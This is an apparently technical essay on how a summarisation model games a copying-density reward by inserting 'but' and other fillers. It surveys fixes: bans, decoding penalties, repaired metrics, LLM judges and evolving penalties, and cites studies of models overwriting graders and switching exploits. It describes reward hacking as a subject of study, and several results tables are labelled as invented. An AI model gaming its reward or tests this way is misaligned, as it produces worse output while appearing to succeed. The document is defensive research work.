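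A 20-word summary contains 18 three-word sequences. If one of them appears twice and only the second appearance counts as a repeat, the ratio is 1/18, or about 0.06. A ban on such repeats catches a model stuck in a loop, but it also forbids mentioning the Bank of England twice and misses repeated phrases of one or two words.

The second rule covers requested names, which are usually that short:

$$\text{ER}(y) = \frac{\text{sentences in } y \text{ that repeat a requested name}}{\text{sentences in } y} \le 0$$

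If a user asks about Apple, this rule penalises the sentence "Apple sued the firm that copied Apple's screen" for naming Apple twice, though the sentence is good English. A sentence that names Apple five times gets the same penalty, and a summary can name Apple once in every sentence without any penalty.

The third rule is the ban on "but". Write $y^*$ for the reference summary:

$$\text{IC}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains "but" and } y^* \text{ does not} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{IC}(y) \le 0$$

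| "But" in the summary | "But" in the reference | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | "Yet" or "though" may be splitting the copied text instead |
| No | Yes | 0 | The summary may have dropped a real contrast |
| Yes | No | 1 | The contrast may be real, and the reference may have omitted it or worded it differently |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | The summary may contain any number of false "but"s |

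Suppose an article says "The council approved the bridge in May but work has not begun", and the reference reads "Work on the bridge has not begun despite approval in May". A summary that copies the article's sentence gets a penalty of 1 for its "but", even though the contrast is true and the word, as part of the copied run, doesn't lower the density.

The model never sees the reference, so it can learn only how likely the word is to be allowed. If 92 per cent of references for similar articles lack "but", and the penalty weight is 0.3, then a summary containing the word loses 0.28 on average, whether or not the contrast is real. A correct conjunction gains perhaps 0.01 on BERTScore. The model therefore scores best by avoiding "but" unless the reference is very likely to contain it. The rule also cannot check summaries of new articles, which have no reference.

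### What a ban has to outweigh

With the weights that Chan and colleagues tuned by hand, adding a "but" that the reference lacks loses more reward than it gains by correcting the summary by one or two levels. On CNN/Daily Mail, they subtracted 0.3 times the level cost and 0.3 times IC from the BERTScore reward, along with a penalty for repetition. The level cost is a third for each level of error, so a "but" that moves a summary one level closer to the request gains 0.1, and one that moves it two levels closer gains 0.2. Either loses 0.3 if the reference lacks the word. On Newsroom-b, where the level weight was 0.4, the gains are 0.13 and 0.27, still less than 0.3.

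With learned multipliers, the comparison changes during training. The multiplier for "but" stops growing once the model stops writing the word, while the multiplier for the level grows with every missed level. After enough missed levels, inserting "but" could become profitable again, until new violations raised its own multiplier. (This follows from the update rule. The paper doesn't report the multipliers for abstractiveness.)

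Inserting "though" gains the same 0.1 and incurs no penalty. Chan and colleagues note that their rule can be extended to other discourse markers, depending on what the model does. Evidence from translation suggests that substitution is likely. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) tried to stop English-to-Czech systems from using given words, and the systems often produced another form of the same word. Training with word stems instead of full words made the bans more effective, but the problem persisted in many cases. "But" has no other forms, so a summariser would have to substitute one of its many near-synonyms.

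### Extending the ban to a list of markers

A natural extension charges only for uses beyond the reference's count. For a list $M$ of discourse markers, write $n_m(y)$ for the number of times marker $m$ appears in the summary:

$$C_M(y) = \sum_{m \in M} \max\big(0,\; n_m(y) - n_m(y^*)\big)$$

This formula is a proposal derived from Chan and colleagues' rule. It does not come from their paper, and it is untested.

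Take the clinic summary with three fillers:

> Locals report the clinic still has kind but experienced nurses there and doctors, though bosses will close it in summer over roof leaks.

Suppose the list is "but", "still", "though", "yet" and "however", and the reference is "The clinic will shut in June, though patients praise its staff". If a summary uses "but", "still" and "though" once each and no other listed word, the penalty is 2, because "but" and "still" each appear once more than in the reference. If a summary has three "but"s and its reference has one, the penalty is also 2, whereas IC would be 0.

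The filler "there" adds no penalty because it isn't on the list. If the reference had used "yet" instead of "though", the penalty would rise to 3 for the same contrast. Counting "but", "though", "yet" and "however" as one group fixes this. The summary then has two contrast markers and the reference has one, whichever word the reference uses. Counting "still" separately brings the penalty to 2 in both cases.

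The $\max$ prevents a summary from earning credit for having fewer markers than its reference. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *LACONIC* when they trained reasoning models to keep their answers within an average length. Their first cost was $(L - B)/B$, where $L$ is the answer's length and $B$ is the budget. It kept rewarding shorter answers even below the budget, which drove the model towards extremely short ones. They replaced it with a cost that is zero for any answer within the budget.

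### Setting the threshold and the weight

A threshold of zero on IC or $C_M$ requires more agreement than two human writers would show. A developer could measure this on DUC-2002, a dataset Chan and colleagues used for length control, which has two reference summaries for each article. With one summary treated as the output and the other as the reference, the average IC or $C_M$ would show how much the constraint penalises ordinary differences between writers.

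If IC were 1 for 4 per cent of such pairs, 0.04 would be a sensible threshold. Each violation would then raise the multiplier by 0.96 of a step, and each clean summary would lower it by 0.04. These changes cancel out when one summary in 25 is a violation, so the multiplier can settle.

The right threshold also depends on what the model can achieve. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) required models of every size to follow its format rules 99 per cent of the time. Its threshold for correctness rose with model size, from 75 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 90 per cent at 3 billion and 95 per cent at 7 billion, because there may be no policy that satisfies a threshold too strict for the model. The models met these thresholds on the training data and did slightly worse on the test data.

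Liu and colleagues let their multiplier fall in another way. The reward uses the clipped cost, but the multiplier's update uses the unclipped average, with $\bar{L}$ as the mean length of the current batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta(\bar{L}/B - 1),\; 0,\; \Lambda\big)$$

The weight falls when the batch is within the budget on average. Its ceiling $\Lambda$ is $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer allowed. This ceiling ensures that an overlong correct answer never scores below a wrong one of acceptable length. On four mathematics benchmarks, this method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell from 51.1 to 50.3 per cent. A rival method with a fixed penalty weight reached 47.2 per cent accuracy with an average answer of 3,277 tokens. The two methods also score length differently, so the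 adaptive weight may not explain the whole gap.

The same split could work for discourse markers. The reward would penalise each summary for its excess markers, and the multiplier would rise when a batch contained more markers overall than its references and fall when it contained fewer.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for a fixed penalty instead, because the learned-multiplier method guarantees the constraint only on average over the policies that training passes through, and averaging the parameters of a large model is infeasible. It applies a fixed weight whenever the average cost exceeds the threshold. To keep the violation within $\epsilon$, the theory requires a weight of at least the maximum reward divided by $\epsilon$, which is 25 for a maximum reward of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.04. In practice the paper uses a moderate weight, which the guarantee may not cover.

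For a single ban, a fixed penalty is simpler, and the calculations above show roughly how large it must be. Learned multipliers are more useful when there are several rules, or when the reward gained by breaking them changes a lot during training.

### Enforcing a rule at decoding

During decoding, when a model turns its probabilities into words, a program can set the probability of "but" to zero. This requires no retraining and no reference summary, but it also removes the word where it marks a real contrast.

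*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduces a softer ban on overused phrases in fiction. When the model completes a listed phrase, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, divides that token's probability by $10^{10s}$, where the strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1, and draws again. If the model draws the same token again, the program keeps it.

At a strength of 0.1, the program divides the probability by ten. Suppose "but" has a probability of 0.9 at a real contrast and the next candidate has 0.05. The reduction leaves "but" at 0.09, so it is still more likely than the other candidate. If "but" has a probability of 0.3 as filler, against 0.2 for the next candidate, it drops to 0.03 and the model will usually choose the other candidate. This works only if the model gives "but" a higher probability at real contrasts than at false ones. Training on density may have made the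 probability equally high in both cases.

With 8,000 banned patterns, the method removed all of them from a 12-billion-parameter model's stories without loss of quality. Banning the first token of each pattern instead cut the quality score to 28 out of 100, because many harmless words start with the same token. However, going back and redrawing reduced throughput by 69 to 96 per cent, depending on the size of the list. Paech and colleagues also used the program's choices to train the model itself, which removed 83 to 92 per cent of the patterns and kept quality within 1 per cent of the original. A ban on a few discourse markers should slow a summariser much less.

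#### A discount on long copied runs

Decoding can also act on copying directly. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* multiplies a candidate summary's probability by a discount for each copied fragment of length $\ell$:

$$d_h(\ell) = 2^{-\ell^2/h^2}$$

The setting $h$ is the fragment length at which the discount equals one half. The paper's moderate penalty has $h = 4$ and its strong one $h = 2$. The program applies the discount word by word, multiplying the probability of the new word by $2^{-(2\ell - 1)/h^2}$ when a fragment grows from $\ell - 1$ to $\ell$ words. At $h = 4$, this factor is 0.96 for the first copied word, 0.44 for the tenth and 0.18 for the twentieth, so the penalty for copying another word increases as the fragment gets longer.

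A model can satisfy this rule too by splitting a fragment. The discounts multiply, so the discount for a whole summary is $2^{-(\ell_1^2 + \cdots + \ell_k^2)/h^2}$. The sum in the exponent is the numerator of density, so cutting a run into pieces of $a$ and $b$ words multiplies the score by $2^{2ab/h^2}$. For the twenty-word flood sentence at $h = 4$, a "but" in the middle multiplies the score by $2^{12.5}$, or about 5,800. The version with "but" therefore scores higher unless the model assigns it less than about 1/5,800 of the probability of the straight copy.

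The paper's results suggest that a lot of splitting took place, though not necessarily with "but". On CNN/Daily Mail, the strong penalty cut the share of four-word sequences copied from the article from 72.1 to 12.6 per cent. The share of words in the common subsequence fell only from 89.4 to 67.4 per cent, but common words inflate that measure. Still, the discount has an advantage over a training reward, because the model's probabilities favour breaks that read naturally.

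A hard limit on the length of copied runs has the same weakness. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, blocked any token that would complete a ten-token sequence on a list drawn from the model's training data. Some outputs were still close copies because the filter had changed only a few tokens, such as one after every ten. Misspellings, changed punctuation and "&" for "and" also let copied text through. The models had not been trained to evade the filter. When it blocked the most likely next token, they produced another and often resumed copying.

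A ban on copying ten words in a row would allow a summariser to copy nine words, change one, copy nine more and so on. That pattern has a density of 81/10 = 8.1, far above 3.3, where Chan and colleagues' lowest level of abstractiveness begins.

### Repairing the measure

The exploit works because density counts a copied run with one inserted word as two unrelated runs. A better matching rule could remove the incentive to insert any filler word, including "there".

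*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) uses such a rule to find passages of books that language models reproduce almost word for word. The rule first merges matching blocks separated by gaps of up to two words and discards blocks shorter than 20 words. It then merges blocks separated by gaps of up to ten words and keeps only blocks of at least 100 words. Words inside the gaps don't count as copied.

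Those minimum lengths suit books, not summaries, but we can still use the merging step when calculating density. We could join two fragments that appear in the same order in both texts with at most two words between them in each. The table applies this untested rule to the flood sentence, counting only copied words towards a fragment's length.

| Version | Ordinary density | Density with gaps bridged |
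|---|---|---|
| Straight copy | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Copy with "but" | 9.52 | 19.05 |
| Copy with six words swapped | 1.50 | 9.80 |
| Copy with the two halves exchanged | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Real paraphrase | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| Paraphrase with "spared" for "covered" | 1.67 | 2.20 |

The six-swap version no longer looks more abstractive than the paraphrase, and "but" gains almost nothing. Reordering still gets around the constraint, and so does a false statement in new words.

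The divisor still leaves a smaller loophole. The clinic summary without fillers has a density of 72/20 = 3.6. Adding two fillers no longer splits its main run, but it lengthens the summary, so the bridged density falls to 72/22 = 3.27, just inside the medium level. Leaving bridged words out of the divisor restores the density to 3.6. Any such change also requires new boundaries between the levels, because 3.3 and 1.3 apply to the old measure. A three-word filler would still break a run, though it would be harder to add without spoiling the sentence.

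#### Combining measures

A second repair is to combine density with something it misses. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* proposes a score called MINT:

$$\text{MINT} = 1 - \text{hmean}(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4, \text{lcsr})$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the summary's $n$-word sequences that occur in the article, lcsr is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the summary, and hmean is the harmonic mean. MINT describes summaries well, but it would make a poor target because one small value sharply lowers a harmonic mean. The six-swap copy has an lcsr of 0.70 but no copied four-word sequence. Without the paper's smoothing of the counts, this copy would have a MINT of 100 per cent.

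Separate limits avoid this because a low value on one measure cannot offset a high value on another. The lcsr is 0.95 for the copy with "but", 0.70 for the six-swap copy and 0.33 for the real paraphrase, so a limit of 0.5 would reject both disguised copies. The limit would need adjusting for real summaries, where common words raise the lcsr.

Adding a score for meaning has the same problem if the scores are combined in a weighted sum. The paper combines MINT with the percentage of factual sentences, giving factuality twice the weight. On CNN/Daily Mail, the combined score rises from 66.7 with no penalty on copying to 74.7 with the strong penalty, although factuality falls from 91.2 to 76.7 per cent. The weighted sum is a reasonable way to compare published systems, but as a training target it would let a summariser offset false statements with wording not copied from the source. A minimum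 level of factuality would prevent this, provided that a program could measure factuality. The best automatic factuality metrics in the paper had a correlation of only 0.44 with human judgements.

### Dividing the checks between code and a language model

Some requirements can't be reduced to counting. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) use code to check the countable ones (length, format and keywords) and leave the rest, such as style and content, to a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. They tested this division on pairs of responses by having the checker pick the one that followed the instruction better. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for each kind of rule that the worse response broke.

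| Checker | Length, format or keywords | Style or content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Language model only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code and language model | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Each checker does badly on the checks meant for the other, and even the combination is wrong about two times in five, but it was still useful as a reward. A version of Tülu 3 trained with both checkers obeyed 84.5 per cent of prompts on IFEval, compared with 81.7 per cent when the language model checked everything and 74.7 per cent with code alone. Its score for general answers on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.9 to 22.0, though a second model's fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

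The reward is the average of two verdicts, each 0 or 1, so a response that passes every coded check but fails the language model's check still earns 0.5. Peng and colleagues mention multiplying the verdicts instead, which would reduce that reward to zero. Multiplication seems safer where gaming is the main worry, though it would leave fewer rewarded responses to learn from.

With QwQ-32B as the judge, running on eight processors, checking took about 180 seconds per batch, or roughly 80 per cent of training time. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts took 120 seconds on one processor, and training with it gave an IFEval score of 80.0.

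Code can use the deletion test to find inserted conjunctions that split a copied run. A language model then judges only whether the article supports the contrasts they imply. The penalty is 1 when the code finds an insertion and the model finds no supporting contrast. This method needs no reference summary, and it doesn't penalise the copied "but" in the council example or one that an editor adds to mark a real contrast. It depends on the model recognising false contrasts, which current models do imperfectly.

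### Penalties that change during training

All these rules respond to exploits that somebody has already noticed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to look for exploits during training. Their method, Dynalize, is for tasks where the main reward comes from a model of human preferences.

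Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their reward scores and whether each scored above average for its prompt. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring responses, since training already discourages low-scoring ones, and describes a flaw as a rule that a judge could apply to a single response. The flaw must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a separate check discards rules that duplicate existing ones. Each round adds at most one rule.

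A smaller model then checks every new response against the active rules. With $r_{\text{RM}}$ as the preference score, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current set of rules, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response breaks rule $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A rule leaves the set when no response in a step breaks it. New rules are written in the background without pausing training.

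Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. They measured quality on outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (scored 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench for creative writing (scored 0 to 100).

| Task | Training | Best score | Final score | Preference score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Preference score only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
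| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Preference score only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When the preference score was the only reward, it kept rising while quality peaked and then declined. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". With evolving penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast at first and fell back once a rule covered it, because the method can act only after an exploit has become visible.

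Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They expanded its original training set of about 30,000 examples with about 15,000 pairs of responses that showed the discovered flaws, then trained the counsellor again. The counsellor's score rose and its quality fell as before, mostly through new exploits. So adding examples of known flaws did not make this learned score safe to optimise.

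The evidence is limited because language models graded both benchmarks, with no human ratings, and each run covered only one task. GLM 5.2 both wrote the rules and served as grader. Two other models regraded the counselling conversations and also preferred the version with penalties.

Suppose 2 per cent of a summariser's outputs contain a false "but" and the reviewing model recognises them all. The chance that a round includes examples from at least two prompts is about 13 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the 40 rounds in a 200-step run does so is above 99 per cent. Recognition is the harder part, because one conjunction in a fluent summary is much less conspicuous than a story about galaxies. The rule could also be too broad, as with Chan and colleagues' ban. A single "Okay" is harmless and only its frequency is a problem, but the judge assesses one response at a time, so it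 penalises every use it recognises.

### Choosing between the options

| Situation | Preferable option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit follows from the arithmetic of a measure that the developer can change | Repair the measure | It removes the gain from all similar edits, not just one word |
| The measure must stay fixed, and good references exist | Charge for markers beyond the reference's count | It is cheap, and mild enough if the threshold allows for human variation |
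| The model is already trained, or summaries of new articles need protection | A soft ban at decoding | It needs neither retraining nor a reference |
| Whether the word is wrong depends on the article | Code to find candidates and a language model to judge them | It spares true contrasts |
| The reward is a learned score with unknown flaws | Evolving penalties | Nobody can list the exploits in advance |

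A developer can combine these approaches. For the summariser that inserted "but", the developer should repair the density measure first, because banning the word would not remove the reward for splitting copied text. The check by code and a language model can then catch false contrasts that appear for other reasons.

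## Testing whether the constraint works

A ban on "but" can make the word rare without helping readers, because the summariser may insert "though" instead or stop reporting real contrasts. A test of the ban has to answer four questions:

1. Did the banned behaviour stop?
2. Did a substitute appear?
3. Did the summaries lose legitimate text?
4. Did quality improve on a held-out measure?

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) classifies attempts to remove one bias from a reward by what happened to the quality people want, and by whether any unwanted feature changed other than the one the fix targets.

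| True quality | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

There is a proof that no score computed on a fixed collection of responses can separate success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Training moves the model towards responses that the collection doesn't represent, so the test needs summaries written by the newly trained model. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such fixes, and none reported the evidence needed to establish success.

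### What the 2021 study leaves untested

Chan and colleagues report no run that has the abstractiveness limit but lacks the ban on "but". Their comparison with hand-tuned weights doesn't separate the two either, because its reward subtracts 0.3 for breaking the same ban. The published tables therefore compare imitation alone with a combination of the BERTScore reward, the penalty for missing the requested level, the limit on repetition and the ban. Any of these could have caused a rise in compliance or MoverScore. The paper also gives no count of "but" before or after the ban, so it doesn't show whether the ban reduced the word's use.

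### The missing experiment

The experiment is to train the same summariser with and without the ban, changing nothing else. The hand-tuned version suits this best, since the ban's weight can be 0.3 in one arm and 0 in the other. With learned multipliers, removing the ban would also change how fast the other multipliers grow, so the two arms would differ in more than the ban.

Both arms should start from the same imitation-trained model and summarise the same test articles at all three levels of abstractiveness. The low level is a control, because a model that may copy freely gains nothing from breaking up copied text. Two more arms with no density target, one with the ban and one without, would show how many real contrasts the ban removes when there is no gaming to stop.

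A script can then look inside the copied passages. It finds each place where copying stops for a word or two and then resumes where it left off, and it records what fills the gap. Here are invented results, in breaks per 100 summaries:

| What breaks the copied run | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "But" | 20 | 5 |
| Another discourse marker | 4 | 13 |
| Another inserted word | 6 | 9 |
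| A synonym or other one-word swap | 30 | 31 |
| Changed punctuation | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 65 | 65 |

The total shows that the summariser breaks up copied text as often as before the ban, although the count in the first row fell by three-quarters. The total is the best main measure because it includes substitutes that nobody thought to list. Some one-word swaps are decent editing, so the difference in the total between the arms matters more than its size.

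The exploit also has to remain possible during the test. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies models that can cheat on programming tasks by overwriting the program that grades them. It measures cheating when the models can overwrite that program and ordinary coding ability when they can't, and reports the two together. For a summariser, this means generating the test summaries without blocking "but" at decoding, because a count of zero with the block in place would show only that the block works.

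Before any training, a test that takes less compute can preview the effect. The imitation-trained model writes, say, 16 summaries of each article, and a script keeps the one with the highest reward, with the ban counted in that reward. If "though" is more common in the selected summaries than in all the samples, the reward favours it, and training will probably make it more frequent. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a fix either by this kind of selection or by training, with at least two different starting models.

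### How many summaries, and how many training runs

A script can count words in every test summary, but a person has to judge whether a "but" marks a false contrast. Suppose the developer expects false contrasts in 20 per cent of summaries without the ban and 5 per cent with it. The usual formula for the number of summaries in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

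The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 per cent level, meaning a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_2 = 0.05$,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.0475)}{0.0225} \approx 72.3$$

So about 73 summaries per arm are enough. Smaller differences need far more, and telling 10 per cent from 5 takes about 432.

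The question about quality also takes more summaries to answer. Suppose two-thirds of summaries contain no other error, and false contrasts occur independently of other errors. If the share of summaries with false contrasts falls from 20 to 5 per cent, the share that are faithful rises only from 53 to 63 per cent. Detecting that rise takes about 378 summaries per arm. With 100 per arm, the number behind each of Chan and colleagues' faithfulness figures, the chance of detecting it would be about 30 per cent.

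These calculations treat each summary as independent evidence, but all the summaries from one training run come from the same model. Depending on the run's seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the articles and the words sampled during training, that model may insert "but" constantly or hardly ever. Suppose the true rate averages 20 per cent but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The uncertainty in one arm's estimate is then as follows.

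| Summaries read | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 73 from one run | 11.0 |
| 10,000 from one run | 10.0 |
| 15 from each of five runs | 6.3 |
| 73 from each of five runs | 4.9 |

Reading 75 summaries from five runs is more informative than reading 10,000 from one.

If the developer compares runs only by rank, they also need a minimum number of runs. Suppose every run without the ban has more false contrasts than every run with it. With three runs per arm, complete separation in either direction would happen by chance 2 times in 20. With four, it would happen 2 times in 70, or about 3 per cent, which meets the usual 5 per cent standard.

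*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, lists what a defensible account of reward hacking should state, including the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. For extractive fragment density, closing the loophole would mean training on a repaired measure that counts copied fragments separated by small gaps as one.

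### Testing the rule on labelled contrasts

The rule that imposes the penalty needs a test of its own, which requires no training. Take 200 summaries containing "but", have readers check each one against its article, and see which ones the rule penalises. Here is an invented result for Chan and colleagues' rule, which goes by whether the reference contains "but":

| Readers' verdict | Rule penalises | Rule allows | Total |
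|---|---|---|---|
| False contrast | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| True contrast | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Precision is the share of penalties that fall on false contrasts, here 48/132, or 36 per cent. Recall is the share of false contrasts that the rule penalises, here 48/60, or 80 per cent. The rule catches most false contrasts, but nearly two-thirds of its penalties fall on legitimate conjunctions.

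Both figures depend on the labelled set. If it also included 20 false contrasts made with "though" or "yet", recall would drop to 48/80, or 60 per cent, since the rule doesn't cover those words. Precision can fall if training succeeds in making false contrasts rare. If only 10 of the next 200 uses of "but" were false, the rule would, at the same rates, penalise 8 of those and 114 of the 190 true contrasts, for a precision of under 7 per cent.

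A penalty that is too blunt can also make the reward higher for a false summary than for a true one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found this kind of overcorrection in reward models. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong answer, which averaged 171, 477 and 184 words respectively. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that bias, favoured shorter answers and could score a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

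The same design works for "but". For each article, the developer writes a true summary that uses the word, a second that states the same facts in two sentences, and a third that makes a false statement without "but". The third should always score lowest. Suppose the true summary with "but" has a BERTScore of 0.40 and the false one has 0.35. If the summary is penalised by 0.3 for using "but" when the reference doesn't, the true summary's score falls to 0.10 and the false summary gets the higher reward.

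To find out whether trained models lose legitimate text, readers can pick test articles whose main point is a contrast and count how many summaries in each arm convey that contrast in any wording. A summary that replaces "but" with two clear sentences still counts as conveying it.

### Do models move to another exploit?

Pang and colleagues suspected that a system prevented from exploiting one feature would find another, which might be harder to interpret. They did not test this. Their suspicion came from seeing their translation system favour different tokens in different runs, which is weak evidence. They had retrained the reward model as well as the translation system, so the favoured token may have changed because the reward did.

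Ippolito and colleagues found that language models can still produce near-copies when a decoding rule forbids exact copying. But the models were not trained under that rule, so the finding doesn't show what a copying penalty does during training.

Lamparth and colleagues provide the most direct test. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on a learned reward and subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four seeds per setting. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Some of it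 may be a by-product of brevity, because hedging takes words, though users get overconfident answers either way.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether a model switches to another known exploit when some are blocked. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with flawed tests that a program could pass in three illegitimate ways. After 180 steps, about 40 per cent of the model's solutions were hacks, meaning they passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy with a different pair of exploits blocked.

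Within 60 steps, the one exploit left open in each copy accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of that copy's hacks. It appeared in 49 to 61 per cent of solutions, depending on which exploit was left open. The overall hacking rate had approached 65 per cent when all three exploits worked, so blocking two of them made little difference.

They also switched one copy to the full tests. Hacking fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but when they restored the flawed tests, it rose to 25 per cent within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training. A summariser that has stopped inserting "but" might likewise resume quickly if later training omits the ban. A developer can check this by briefly training a copy without the ban.

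The evidence from Baldo and colleagues, whose method writes new penalties during training, is more mixed. In 200 steps of training a counselling model, the method accepted 20 penalties, the last at step 187, so new faults kept appearing. That doesn't prove substitution, because the model trained without penalties showed many of the same faults. At the end of training, that model's replies matched more than four of the 20 fault descriptions on average, compared with fewer than two for the penalised model. The penalties therefore reduced the listed faults overall, although this count leaves out any faults that nobody had described. In creative writing, the method added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, dropped it once no sampled story triggered it, and had to restore it at step 45.

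A simple penalty also worked in one case. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small testbed in which researchers can measure a model's true reward as well as the reward it trains on. A 7-billion-parameter model had already learned to cheat. When the researchers applied a fixed penalty each time they detected cheating, the model's true reward recovered and kept improving.

These results plausibly differ because the penalties covered different amounts of the exploit. In the testbed, the penalty applied whenever the researchers detected cheating, whereas Beigi and colleagues penalised particular methods and left another available. A ban on "but" is closer to the second case, since it leaves every other filler word available. None of these experiments involved summaries, so they suggest that substitution is likely but don't show how often it would happen.

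### What a theorem implies about lists of bans

Could a long enough list of bans make a proxy safe? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a result that bears on this. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a summariser, it gives the probability of each next word. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

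$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy but worsens the true result. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. The set of all policies qualifies, as does the set of policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies in exactly the same order. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

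An invented example shows why the condition is so strict. A model can write a paraphrase, a copy or gibberish. Readers value these at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.3 and 0, so both rank the three outputs in the same order. A model that always copies averages 0.8 with readers and 0.3 on the proxy. A model that paraphrases half the time and writes gibberish otherwise averages 0.5 on both. Training on the proxy would favour the second model, although readers would prefer the first.

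Subtracting penalties from a reward function produces another reward function. Under the theorem's conditions, a list of bans of any length therefore rules out hacking only if the combined score ranks every policy as the true reward does. The same applies if "but" is deleted from the vocabulary, because that creates a smaller problem of the same kind.

The theorem establishes that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. It doesn't establish how harmful that change would be or how likely training is to produce it, so it doesn't imply that bans are useless or that a new exploit will appear. A list of bans can count as hackable whether it prevents nearly all the damage or none. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackable rewards often go unhacked.

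It may not strictly apply to a real summariser, because a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only a small subset of all possible policies, and that subset might not contain an open set.

The result for a finite set of policies is more encouraging. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then has a nontrivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but it gives no reason to think that density with a few bans is one. Skalse and colleagues advise validating a policy trained on a learned reward before using it, and the four questions are a way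 to do that.

### Checking summaries that have no reference

Chan and colleagues' rule needs reference summaries, which are not available once the summariser is in use, so the developer has to rely on checks such as the deletion test. Before release, the developer runs the deletion test on the approved model's test summaries to measure how often inserted words normally split copied text, and has readers check a sample of the flagged cases.

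Suppose the normal rate is 3 per cent of summaries, and the system writes 1,000 a week. The standard error is then about 0.54 percentage points, so a week above 4.6 per cent is more than three standard errors too high and is worth investigating. The cause may be harmless, such as a new section of the newspaper that contains more contrasts, or longer articles that lead to longer summaries. But if each new version of the model summarises the same trip-wire articles, which contain no contrasts, and the rate rises there too, the model has changed.

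### When to drop the target

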